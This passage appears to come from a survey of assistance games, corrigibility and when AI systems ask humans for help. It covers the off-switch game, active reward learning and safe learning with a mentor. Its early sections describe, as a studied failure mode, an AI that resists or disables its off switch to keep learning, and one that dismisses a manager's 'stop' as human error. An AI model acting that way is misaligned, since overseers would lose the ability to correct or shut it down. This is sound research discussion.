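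The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten explains it with an AI that is unsure whether people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, so the AI can rule out blue paperclips. If it guesses between the remaining two, it has an even chance of being wrong, so it may do better to let people switch it off and pursue what they want themselves.

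MIRI objects that the AI has a better option: it can refuse to be switched off, find out which theory is correct, and then act on it. For example, it might expect to score 50 by acting on its current guess, 60 by letting people take over and 95 by staying on to learn more. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist the switch while it is still uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noted this problem in 2016. In their game, the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information about U. They warned that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

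This does no harm if the AI's final conclusion is right. It is dangerous if the true reward was never among the AI's candidates, or if the AI misunderstands how people express what they want. Suppose the law requires the company to keep the archive, but the assistant considers only whether an employee might use it. The assistant investigates thoroughly and correctly concludes that no employee ever will. When the manager shouts "stop", none of the assistant's hypotheses can explain the shout, so it attributes the shout to human error. Asking more questions about employees would make the assistant more confident without correcting its mistake.

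Astral Codex Ten published a debate about the objection between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who co-authored the CIRL and off-switch papers and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. They disagreed partly about whether anyone knows how to build such an AI. Current systems learn by trial and error on a score, with no obvious place to add uncertainty about the goal. Russell replied that this is a fact about deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and that future systems may combine it with more programmable methods.

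They also disagreed about how much it helps to replace a fixed objective with a rule for learning one. Russell compared the critics to someone who dismisses a proven square-root algorithm because it doesn't directly give the root of a particular number. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct learning rule is almost certainly much simpler than a full description of human preferences. But he denied that anyone has such a rule, and added that a wrong one doesn't make an AI more willing to shut down.

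Russell also argued that the AI would still let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper. Its beliefs about what people want start out weak and converge gradually, so it still has something to learn when people try to switch it off. This is a good reply for an AI that still considers people the best available source on the question. It doesn't help with an AI that expects to learn more by staying on, or one whose candidate rewards are all wrong.

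An AI's uncertainty about its objective seems valuable as a temporary protection, because full certainty may be a long way off, and an AI that defers in the meantime gives people time to improve its model of them. But uncertainty doesn't protect designers from all their own mistakes about human values, because they still have to get the candidate rewards and the model of human answers approximately right.

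### When the human knows less than the AI

The off-switch game also assumes the human knows everything the AI knows. The manager who has never looked inside the archive doesn't fit this assumption. Garber and colleagues gave each player its own private information and found that, even with a perfectly rational human, the best joint plan sometimes has the AI act without asking.

Their main example is also about deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The AI obtains code to delete the files. The code is equally likely to be the legacy kind, which works only on 1.0, or the modern kind, which works only on 2.0, and only the AI knows which it has. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

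| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks "shall I run it?" and says nothing else. A human on version 1.0 expects an average of −1 and refuses, while a human on version 2.0 expects +2 and agrees. The overall average is 1. Now suppose the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code gains 3 on version 1.0 and loses 1 on version 2.0, for an average of 1. With modern code, the human on version 1.0 refuses and the human on version 2.0 gains 5, for an average of 2.5. This raises the overall average to 1.75, so always asking is not optimal.

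The second plan does better partly because a human who knows the plan can tell from the question that the code is modern. The AI could also say which kind of code it has. The human could then approve exactly the two cases with a positive payoff, for an average of 2, so the AI would lose nothing by always deferring. Garber and colleagues prove that this is true whenever the AI can communicate everything it has observed.

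Partly improving what the human knows or what the AI can communicate can make the AI wait for the human less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always waits when the human knows only the first digit of the version number. If the human learns the full number, the best plan has the AI wait for only one of the two kinds of code. Letting the AI send one additional message can change the best plan from always waiting to almost never waiting. In each case the extra information makes a better combination of actions available, and that combination may require the AI to act alone.

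These plans earn the human more, but Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff in the model may leave out some of what the human cares about, in which case an AI that avoids shutdown to maximise it is a concern. They also assume a single round, a shared payoff and no penalty for asking, and say they don't know how often such cases arise in practice. Still, a designer can't assume that a better-informed person will make the AI defer more.

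### Deference that doesn't depend on uncertainty

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, removes the dependence on what the AI knows. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi gives the agent five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. Deference, which is +1 if the agent waits for the human and −1 if it acts alone or shuts itself down.
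2. Keeping the off switch working.
3. Truthfulness, which is +1 if everything it tells the human is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact, which penalises actions that change how achievable a range of other goals would be.
5. The task itself.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights far enough apart that a lower priority can't outweigh a higher one. In the archive case, the task is worth between −100 and 10. If the bonus for waiting exceeds 110 by enough to cover the other scores, the assistant waits regardless of what it believes about the files. Nayebi proves that in a one-round off-switch game the best policy is always to wait, regardless of what each player knows or how irrational the human is. This avoids both fully updated deference and the reversals that Garber and colleagues found.

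This is what the earlier comparison called a permission rule, built into the objective. Like other permission rules, it makes the agent wait even when the human's decision is worthless, so Nayebi's assistant would defer even to the manager who tosses a coin. Nayebi shows that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, so an agent can have either without the other. To guarantee that people don't lose out on average, he assumes that they stop the agent whenever their information favours stopping it, and that switching it off is not harmful on average.

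A real system would have to learn the scores from data, and designers would need to make them accurate. Nayebi proves that small errors in the scores lead to a correspondingly small chance of violating the safety properties. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also does without uncertainty about what the human wants. Its subject is when to use limited human oversight.

### Testing assistance games with people

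Until recently, most assistance games beyond tiny examples were too hard to solve, because the AI has to plan for every possible goal and for everything it might learn later. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation by an exponential factor, using the fact that the human already knows θ. The method also works with humans who are not perfectly rational. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) studies players who meet repeatedly, and gives the first efficient learning algorithms with guarantees for that setting. It measures success by how far the players fall short of the best joint policies in hindsight.

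Laidlaw and colleagues studied a much larger problem, in which an AI helps a person build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft. Only the person can see the blueprint. The house occupies part of a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, which allows around 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Both players gain a point whenever either one correctly places or removes a block, and lose a point whenever either one does so incorrectly.

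A standard reinforcement learning method failed because most of the blocks the AI placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers' method, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict the blueprint and the human's next action, then uses those predictions to search through possible sequences of moves. It builds on AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess.

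To simulate the human that the assistant would train with, the researchers first tried models that choose nearly optimal actions, which is close to the usual assumption in the theory. These models predicted real people's actions poorly and built far too fast. One completed 79% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people. This is direct evidence that the assumed model of human behaviour can be badly wrong even in a simple building task. The researchers got better results by combining planning with imitation of recordings of five people at work.

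With the better simulated human, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built about 3% and reduced the human's actions only to 241. The researchers then had 16 people each build the same house alone and with three different assistants. On average, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed the others of the same kind.

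However, AssistanceZero never asks a question. It can only move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, so it learns about the goal by watching. The experiment shows that an AI can usefully maintain uncertainty over an enormous number of goals, but not when it would choose to ask or how well it would handle spoken answers. The researchers compared it with imitation, which is only the first stage of RLHF, but not with full RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to the game.

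Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to extend the approach to chatbots. Each message would count as an action, one language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, because it would be rewarded for completing the task instead of for a single reply. For a coding assistant, the hidden goal could be a set of tests the finished program must pass, including some the user never sees. The assistant would therefore benefit from looking for bugs the user hadn't noticed.

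## Choosing when to ask and which question to ask

AssistanceZero learned by watching, so it never had to weigh a question against the interruption it would cause. An assistant that can ask questions has to decide when to ask and which question to ask. The standard tool for both is the value of information, which is how much better the assistant expects its decision to be if it hears the answer first.

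### The price of an interruption

Suppose that the person who answers about the archive is always right, and that each question costs 1, on the same scale as the files. If q is the chance that somebody needs the archive, the assistant's options are worth:

- deleting without asking: 10(1 − q) − 100q, or 10 − 110q
- doing nothing: 0
- asking, then deleting only if nobody needs the files: 10(1 − q) − 1, or 9 − 10q.

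Asking is better than deleting when q is above 1%, and better than doing nothing when q is below 90%. At the assistant's estimate of 20%, asking is worth 7, deleting −12 and doing nothing 0.

Below 1%, the question would prevent a loss of 100 less than once in a hundred times, which isn't enough to justify the interruption. Above 90%, the answer would nearly always be to keep the files, which the assistant would have done anyway. A more disruptive interruption narrows the range from both ends. If interrupting counts as a loss of 5, asking is worthwhile only between 5% and 50%, and if it counts as a loss of more than about 9.1, asking is never worthwhile.

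Human error also narrows the range of q in which asking is worthwhile. With the manager from the earlier example, whose error rates were 5% and 10%, asking at a price of 1 is worthwhile only when q is between about 1.7% and 44%.

Uncertainty alone is a poor reason to ask. The assistant is most uncertain about the archive when q is 50%, but a perfect answer is worth only 5 there, before subtracting the penalty for asking. The answer is worth most, about 9.1, when q is 1 in 11, because deleting and keeping then have equal expected value.

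Whether to ask also depends on the stakes. For a temporary file whose payoffs are all a hundredth as large (+0.1 if nobody needs it, −1 if somebody does), a perfect answer is never worth more than about 0.09, so the assistant shouldn't ask if asking subtracts 1. The newcomer's "major decision" can then be defined as one that the answer could change, with an expected improvement greater than the loss from asking.

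The weak point is that q is the assistant's own estimate. If the true chance is 20% but the assistant puts it at 0.1%, it will delete the archive without asking, and nothing in the calculation will reveal the error.

### Calculating the value before each action

The robot in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* makes this calculation while it works. For each question Q it might ask, it computes

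value of Q = Σ P(answer) × V(beliefs after that answer) − V(current beliefs)

Here V is the expected value of the best action available under those beliefs. If the best question is worth more than a threshold c, the robot asks it. The designers choose c by trying values until the robot asks about as often as they want, so c serves as the penalty for asking.

An implementation of V has to average over the possible goals first and then pick one action. The formula printed in the paper picks the best action for each goal separately and then averages. In the archive case, this gives 8 before the question (10 in 80% of cases, 0 in the rest) and an average of 8 after it. With this formula, every question would have a value of zero. The paper's description in words fits the correct order, so the formula is probably a slip in notation.

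The main test was a simulated car on a crowded highway. At one point the car is stuck behind a slower one and can't move further left. An aggressive driver might want to move right and overtake, while a cautious one might prefer to slow down, so the car asks. Twenty-two people answered the car's questions on a web page, over five drives with each of three methods. One used the value of information, one asked when the car was very uncertain how good its best action was, and one asked at random times.

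| Average result | Value of information | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 8.24 | 10.33 | 8.81 |
| Questions repeated at consecutive steps | 0 | 8.51 | 1.03 |
| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| "Asked at the important decision points", out of 7 | 5.32 | 4.00 | 4.23 |

Most of the uncertainty method's questions were repeats. Presumably the answers often failed to remove the uncertainty that triggered them, so the method asked again. The value-of-information method avoids this because it assigns zero value to a question that won't change the next action. The study was small, and the researchers told participants to express consistent preferences, which people don't always do unprompted.

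The robot also assumes that each question will be its last on that drive. This keeps the calculation manageable but undervalues questions that are useful only in combination. For example, asking the manager which departments have used the archive might not settle whether to delete it, but would show the assistant whom to ask next. The robot further assumes that the person will answer immediately, which the researchers acknowledge may be difficult in city traffic.

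### Rules that measure information instead

To calculate the value of information exactly, a system has to work out what it would do after every possible answer to each question it might ask. Many methods use a substitute that takes less computation.

The most common is information gain. Mindermann and colleagues write it as

H(answer) − E[H(answer | true reward)]

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is large when the system can't predict the answer. The second subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the system knew exactly what the person wanted. Suppose it asks someone to choose between two identical flights. The answer is a coin toss, so the first term is 1 bit, but it would be a coin toss whatever the person's preferences, so the second term is also 1 bit and the question scores 0.

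An older rule, volume removal, favours the question that is expected to eliminate the largest share of the remaining candidate rewards. With error-free answers, this works like a good game of Twenty Questions, where each question halves the possibilities. It can go wrong when the system expects noisy answers. If a question offers two identical flights, every candidate reward gives each answer a probability of one half, so either answer halves every candidate's weight. A version of the rule that counts this loss before rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 gives this uninformative question the highest score.

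Information gain avoids that mistake, but it treats everything there is to learn about a person as equally useful. Suppose an assistant has to choose between nightly and weekly backups for a manager who, as far as it knows, is equally likely to want nightly backups, want weekly ones or not care. The right schedule is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and either is worth 0.5 to a manager who doesn't care. The assistant could ask "Do you want nightly backups?" or "Do you care which schedule I use?" Each question separates one possibility from the other two, so each yields about 0.92 bits of information.

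Only the first question helps. If the manager says yes, the assistant chooses nightly backups and scores 1. If the manager says no, it chooses weekly ones and expects 0.75. The average is about 0.83, up from 0.5 without asking. After the second question, the assistant still has no reason to prefer either schedule, so it expects 0.5.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, object to information gain in general as a way to choose questions, because a system that tries to pin down the whole reward function asks about differences that rarely or never affect behaviour. Doubling every weight, for instance, leaves the order of preference unchanged, and some weights matter only in situations that hardly ever arise.

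In one earlier alternative, maximum regret, the system picks two plausible reward functions where mistaking one for the other would lead to a much worse outcome, and asks the person to choose between the best plan under each. The drawback, as Ellis and colleagues point out, is that the system must be able to find the best plan for any reward function it considers.

Their own rule is to pick the question Q that maximises

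E over answers [ E over w, w′ [ f(R_w, R_w′) ] ]

Here w and w′ are two sets of reward weights drawn from the posterior after the answer, and f measures how similarly they behave. For example, f could measure whether they rank a list of outcomes in the same order. Once all plausible sets of weights agree on everything f measures, no further question is worth asking, even if the weights themselves still differ. Information gain is a special case, with a particular choice of f.

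Ellis and colleagues tested the rule on problems where the system learns in one setting and acts in another. In one, a simulated robot arm learns where to hold a spoon for a patient, and what it learns has to work on a different model of arm. In another, the system learns what counts as good writing from comments on a veterinary forum and applies this to a philosophy forum. Rewards learned with the new rule transferred up to 85% better than those learned with information gain. The answers came from a simulated person who agreed with the true reward about 95% of the time, so the results don't show whether real people would find the questions easy to answer. The designer also has to supply f and know roughly where the system will be used.

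### Active Inverse Reward Design

The designer of a reward function can also be the person who answers the questions. Mindermann and colleagues give the example of Alice, who is building an assistant that buys plane tickets. She wants cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a red-eye (an overnight flight). She first tells the assistant to minimise the price, and it picks a $6 flight with a layover. When she adds a penalty for layovers, it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she thinks she is finished. But she has forgotten about red-eyes, because the assistant never wrongly picked one in her examples, and it wrongly picks one on its next purchase.

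An earlier method, inverse reward design, treats Alice's reward function only as evidence about what she wants in the examples she tested. This makes the assistant rightly uncertain about red-eyes but doesn't resolve the uncertainty, since Alice has revealed only which flight was best. Active Inverse Reward Design resolves it by asking her to choose between two reward functions that are both wrong because they ignore layovers. One would lead the assistant to buy a $6 red-eye and the other an $8 daytime flight. Alice would pay $3 to avoid the red-eye and the daytime flight costs only $2 more, so she picks the second. The assistant learns about red-eyes from her choice, even though she would never have bought either flight.

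The researchers tried two kinds of question. In the first, the designer chooses from a short list of complete reward functions. In the second, most of the weights are fixed and the designer sets one or a few, much like moving a slider and watching how the behaviour changes. For both kinds, the system picks the question with the highest information gain.

They tested the method on a flight-buying task, with 100 flights described by 20 features each, and on a 10 × 10 grid with 20 hot or cold objects to approach or avoid. The system usually started with a million candidate reward functions. Singling out one of a million candidates would take about 20 yes-or-no questions, even with perfect answers. The experiments allowed 20 questions, some with more than two possible answers. They then measured how well the system did in 100 environments it hadn't seen.

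In a smaller test with 10,000 candidates, short lists chosen at random did better in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Longer lists did better than short ones at first. Choosing questions by information gain improved on random choice, especially later on, when a random question was unlikely to address what was still uncertain. The simulated designer was as accurate with long lists as with short ones, which the researchers admit is unrealistic.

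In some runs, the true reward depended on combinations of features, but the system assumed that each feature counted separately. It became confident and still performed badly in new environments. The assistant that asks about employees when the law is what matters fails in the same way, and choosing questions well only makes this failure happen sooner.

Simple questions about separate features were enough for the system to learn combinations of features, as long as it could represent those combinations. But it couldn't learn about a feature that never appeared in the training environment. If none of Alice's example flights had been a red-eye, no question based on those flights would have revealed how she feels about red-eyes.

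### Asking about behaviour that hasn't happened

One way around this limit is to ask about imagined situations. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents a system called ReQueST that does this before it acts. The paper illustrates the aim with the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a train so that it harms one person instead of several. A person who counts only consequences and a person who follows strict moral rules agree about most situations, such as when one track is empty, so the system can't tell them apart by asking about those. It needs to ask about the rare case where they disagree, even if it has never seen one.

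ReQueST first explores without human input and learns a model of how its environment works. It then uses the model to generate short pieces of behaviour, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. It learns a reward function from these labels and uses that function to plan its actions.

Ideally, the system would invent the behaviour with the highest value of information. Reddy and colleagues explain that it can't calculate this, because it would have to work out the best policy after every possible set of labels, in an environment it doesn't yet know. It uses four substitutes, and invents behaviour that

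- its reward models disagree about most. It trains several models on the same labels, and disagreement between them indicates uncertainty.
- it currently considers best. If the person disagrees, this exposes reward hacking before the system has done anything.
- it currently considers worst, to check that it recognises danger.
- is as different as possible from anything the person has already labelled.

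The clearest test was a simple navigation task in which the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. During training it started in the corner far from the trap, but during testing it started in the opposite corner, with the trap in its way. Two comparison methods could ask only about places the agent reached in training, so they never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position, and its agent never entered one.

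The second kind of question also worked. The agent's early examples showed neutral ground in one corner and the goal further up and to the right, so the system inferred that going even further in that direction would be better still. When it asked about the far corner, the simulated user labelled it neutral, and the system corrected its mistake before the agent moved.

The researchers designed the navigation task so that ordinary exploration would miss the trap, and they supplied the model of how the agent moves. When testing and training started in the same place, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods and sometimes worse. In a separate test on handwritten digits, the user's first labels covered only 5 to 9 and the test used 0 to 4, but the model that generated the images had already been trained on all ten digits. The method can ask about situations the person hasn't labelled, but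 only if its model can generate them. For example, an assistant whose model of the office contains no lawyers won't ask about a legal archive.

A third test used a car-racing video game, where the most useful questions showed the car leaving the road. Questions in this game worked best when the invented driving stayed realistic, since strange images are hard to judge. The tests used only simulated users, and a real person may find it harder to judge an imagined case than an actual one. The agent may also enter dangerous states at the start, while it explores to build its model.

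### Asking in batches, and asking for as long as it pays

In the best-known method of learning from human judgements, the system asks questions during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, is the direct ancestor of RLHF. As Mindermann and colleagues describe it, the system takes samples of its own behaviour and asks a person to compare pairs that its reward model is uncertain about. This is active reward learning, since the system chooses what to ask. But the answers improve a policy for later use, and nothing in the method makes the finished system stop and check when it faces an actual decision.

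*Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* describes the post-training of current language models as "explore then exploit": developers gather information first, then use it without gathering more. The paper uses a problem simple enough to analyse to show why this is risky over a long deployment. An agent repeatedly chooses among several actions. Each action produces one of two outcomes with unknown probabilities, and a person has an unknown preference between the outcomes. The agent can ask the person about any action, but each question reduces its reward by 1. The agent's regret is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best action.

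However long the agent explores, it may settle on the wrong action. Since it never asks again, it then loses a little at every later step. In the paper's terms, its regret grows linearly with time.

Thompson sampling, a popular method for such problems, does no better. It chooses each action with the probability that the action is best. Asking a question always has a reward of −1 and every other action has a reward of at least 0, so asking is never best and the agent never does it. The agent therefore learns nothing about the person and keeps choosing actions at random.

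Information-directed sampling weighs what an action costs against what the agent learns from it. At each step, the agent minimises

(expected regret)² ÷ information gained

In the archive case, a fully informed assistant would score 8 on average. Asking scores −1 this turn, for a regret of 9, and deleting scores −12, for a regret of 20. Both would reveal whether anybody needs the files (deleting would because anybody who needed them would complain), which is worth about 0.72 bits. The ratio of squared regret to information gained is 81 ÷ 0.72, or about 112, for asking and 400 ÷ 0.72, or about 554, for deleting. Doing nothing has a regret of 8 but teaches the assistant nothing, so its ratio is infinite. The assistant asks because asking has the lowest ratio.

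The paper proves that regret under this rule grows no faster than about T^¾, where T is the number of steps, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. In simulations with 16 actions, regret grew more slowly, at roughly the square root of T. Agents that stopped asking after exploring for 3,200 or even 16,000 steps often failed to find the best action.

By the same analysis, an AI that checks with people on a fixed schedule also has linear regret. If it asks once every hundred steps forever, it loses at least 1 every hundred steps. This loss is unnecessary if the agent's model of people is sound, but designers who don't trust the model may be glad to accept it as protection against an agent that is confident and wrong.

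### Finding out what one person wants

A chatbot trained with RLHF learns what people generally like, but not necessarily what a particular user wants. By 2025, researchers were using the same tools to learn individual preferences, which they treated as a further stage of alignment. Suppose a user asks for a three-day trip to Hawaii without naming an island. If the chatbot assigns Oahu a 50% probability and a plan for the wrong island is worthless, asking which island would double the plan's expected value. Asking whether the user prefers bullet points would probably add little.

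Older methods left the designer to list the candidate rewards. Developers can now prompt a language model to suggest what the user might want and how likely each possibility is, though its list may be incomplete. Developers can also use simulated users to train models to ask questions. In ColBench, introduced by Zhou and colleagues in 2025, an agent works with a simulated user over several turns to produce work such as code or web pages. Such benchmarks measure how well models recognise that a request is ambiguous, but a model also needs to know what form its question should take.

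*A Markovian Formalism for Active Querying* (Ijju, 2023) sorts queries by what the person provides: a label for one example, a choice between two, a demonstration, a judgement about a single feature, or a correction in words. A choice between two options is easy to give but carries at most 1 bit of information, while a demonstration carries far more but takes more effort.

The obvious question, "Is that everything you want?", may be the least useful. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) argue in *Goal Alignment* that it is bound to fail, because what people leave out depends partly on what they believe about the machine. In their example, someone asks a household robot for a cup of tea, expecting it to use good tea leaves, and would say yes if asked whether tea is all they want. But the robot would use the nearest leaves, which are poor.

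An alternative is to ask how the person imagines the job being done. Suppose the person describes a plan in which the robot climbs a ladder to fetch the good tea leaves. The robot can't climb ladders, but it can work out that the plan would end with tea made from the good leaves and a ladder by the cupboard. The person's real goal must be part of that outcome. The robot can then ask about the details and learn that the person cares about which leaves it uses but not about where the ladder ends up.

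## Asking for help before actions that cannot be undone

In the example of information-directed sampling, the assistant could find out whether anyone needed the archive by deleting it, since anyone who did would complain. Learning this way is workable if the assistant can make up a loss of 100 over the following months. If the archive holds the only copy of the company's designs and losing it would close the business, the complaint comes too late to help.

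### Why trial and error fails

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example of the problem. An agent has two actions, *a* and *b*. In one possible world, *a* earns a reward of 1 at every step, while *b* leads to a state where the agent earns 0 forever. In another, *a* and *b* are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't find out safely. Whatever rule it follows, its regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of the worlds.

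Most learning theory avoids the problem of such traps. Some researchers assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, and others return it to the starting point after each attempt. Researchers also commonly judge an agent only on how well it does from its current state. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent stuck in a trap then counts as a success, because all its remaining actions are equally good.

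These assumptions are reasonable for a board game or a simulator. But Kosoy observes that in sufficiently general environments, algorithms that rely on them eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they try everything. That rules them out for surgery, or for flying a spaceship that nobody can simulate accurately.

### From a sum to a product

Learning theory usually adds up an agent's rewards. By that measure, an agent with a 99.9% chance of acting safely at each step does very well, with an expected 999 safe steps out of 1,000. But if one unsafe step ends everything, what matters is the chance that all 1,000 steps are safe:

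0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The agent therefore has about a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe. To keep the total risk near 1%, it would need to be about 99.999% safe at each step.

An average risk that falls as runs get longer isn't enough either. Suppose the risk at each step of a run of T steps is 1/√T, which is 10% for a run of 100 steps and 1% for a run of 10,000. The average risk shrinks towards zero, as the usual standard requires, but the chance of completing the run falls from about 1 in 38,000 to practically zero.

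### A model of asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, build a model around the product. At each step:

1. The agent receives an input x, which describes its situation.
2. It chooses an action or queries a mentor. If it queries, the mentor shows what they would do in that situation, and the agent does the same.
3. The action has a payoff μ between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened before.

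The agent never sees the payoffs. People can observe whether a disaster happened but rarely how likely it was. A driver who runs a red light and gets home safely hasn't learned how likely a crash was.

Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. The agent's regret is the difference between the mentor's product and its own:

regret = ∏ μₜ(xₜ, mentor's action) − ∏ μₜ(xₜ, agent's action)

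If the mentor has a 99% chance of getting through the run and the agent has a 95% chance, the regret is 0.04. Plaut and his co-authors want the total regret, not just the average per step, to approach zero as runs get longer. They also want the agent to become self-sufficient, so the share of steps at which it asks for help must approach zero. The designer sets the agent's caution according to the planned length of the run, so an agent built for a longer run is more careful from the start.

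The mentor can make mistakes. But if the mentor is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, both products are close to zero, so low regret means little. The researchers suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

### Local generalization

An agent that can infer nothing about one situation from another has to ask every time. Plaut and his co-authors therefore assume local generalization, which means that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

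|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

Here m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between situations x and x′, and L is a constant. Suppose the mentor deleted the 2014 invoice folder, and the assistant is considering whether to delete the 2015 folder. If L is 1 and the distance between the two situations is 0.02, copying the deletion lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 2 percentage points, compared with what the mentor would do with the 2015 folder.

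Whether this assumption holds depends on how the inputs describe the world. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues gives the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, which probably carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped above 3 mm, a description based only on size would violate the assumption, and a better description would place the two spots far apart. The agent needs an accurate measure of how far its current situation is from those it has asked about, but it doesn't need to know the description or the value of L.

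This requirement is hard to meet, because an assistant that compares archives by age and size might treat a legally protected archive as almost identical to one the mentor deleted.

### Why occasional questions aren't enough in general

Even with local generalization, the first result is negative. If the share of steps at which the agent asks for help shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer, then in the worst case its expected regret approaches 1. This means the mentor would certainly avoid catastrophe and the agent would almost certainly cause one. The result holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

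For the proof, Plaut and colleagues divide the numbers between 0 and 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. They choose the safe action separately for each section, so asking about one section reveals nothing about the next. The risk of the wrong action is zero at the edges of a section and highest in the middle, so the safe action can change at the border without violating local generalization.

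Take a run of a million steps with L = 1, 1,000 queries and 10,000 sections. At least 90% of the sections never contain a query, so the agent guesses at about 900,000 steps and is wrong at about 450,000 of them. Each wrong action adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000. Together, though, they reduce the chance of getting through the run to about

e^(−450,000 ÷ 40,000) = e^(−11.25)

or 1 in 77,000. The mentor would get through for certain.

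The proof needs many more sections than queries and many fewer sections than steps. With 1,000 sections, the agent could ask once in each and know the safe action everywhere. With a million, each mistake would carry so little risk that an agent that was wrong at every step would still have more than a 60% chance of getting through. A suitable number of sections always exists in a long enough run if the share of steps at which the agent asks shrinks toward zero as runs get longer.

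### When a limited number of questions is enough

In that construction, the mentor's choices had no pattern from one section to the next. The positive result instead requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class of policies that an agent could learn if no mistake were fatal. Either of two conditions is sufficient.

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is roughly the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner by choosing which inputs it sees.
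- The class has a finite VC dimension, and the inputs aren't too concentrated. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of two actions. The second requirement stops an adversary from picking exact inputs, though it may still influence how likely they are.

For example, the mentor might delete every file older than a certain age, and the agent might not know the cut-off. The class of possible cut-off rules has a VC dimension of 1, because any single file could fall on either side of the cut-off, but no cut-off deletes a newer file and keeps an older one. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite if ages can be any number in a range, because an adversary can always present another file whose age is in the part of the range where the agent is still unsure. If the ages arrive more or less at random, few files fall in that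 part once it is small.

The algorithm starts with a finite list of candidate policies that approximates the class, and gives them equal weights. At each step, it does the following:

1. With a small probability, it asks the mentor regardless of the situation. It lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
2. It selects a candidate, favouring those with higher weights, and checks which action that candidate proposes.
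3. It searches its record for the most similar situation in which the mentor took the same action.
4. If that situation is further away than a set threshold, it asks the mentor, copies the mentor's action and adds it to the record.
5. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The record must contain the same action in a similar situation. If the assistant proposes deleting the contracts from 2012, a record of the mentor keeping those from 2011 doesn't help. The assistant needs a similar case in which the mentor deleted something.

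This check addresses a weakness of using the value of information to decide when to ask. An assistant using that method would delete the archive without asking if it wrongly put the chance that the archive is needed at 0.1%. With the check, the assistant asks before deleting its first archive, however confident it is, if archives are very different from anything it has seen the mentor delete.

The proof bounds the total added risk by multiplying the number of mistakes by the most that one mistake can add. The weighting method, a variant of a standard algorithm called Hedge, limits how often the agent differs from the mentor. The distance check limits the added risk of each mistake to L times the threshold. For longer runs, the designer lowers the threshold fast enough to outweigh the growing number of mistakes. The agent still doesn't have to ask constantly because, within a bounded range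 of inputs, only a limited number of situations can be far from everything in the record.

Suppose a single number describes each situation, and ignore constants and logarithms. With the settings in the 2025 paper, an agent that runs for 100 million steps asks for help about a million times, or on 1% of steps. It makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.0001 to the risk, for a total of at most about 0.01, or 1%.

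When each situation is described by ten numbers, the bounds are far worse. The agent may ask for help at up to 43% of the steps, and the bound on the added risk is also 43%. Bringing both down to 1% would take a run of 10⁴⁴ steps. These are upper limits, and a real agent might do better, but ten numbers would be very few for describing an office or a hospital.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

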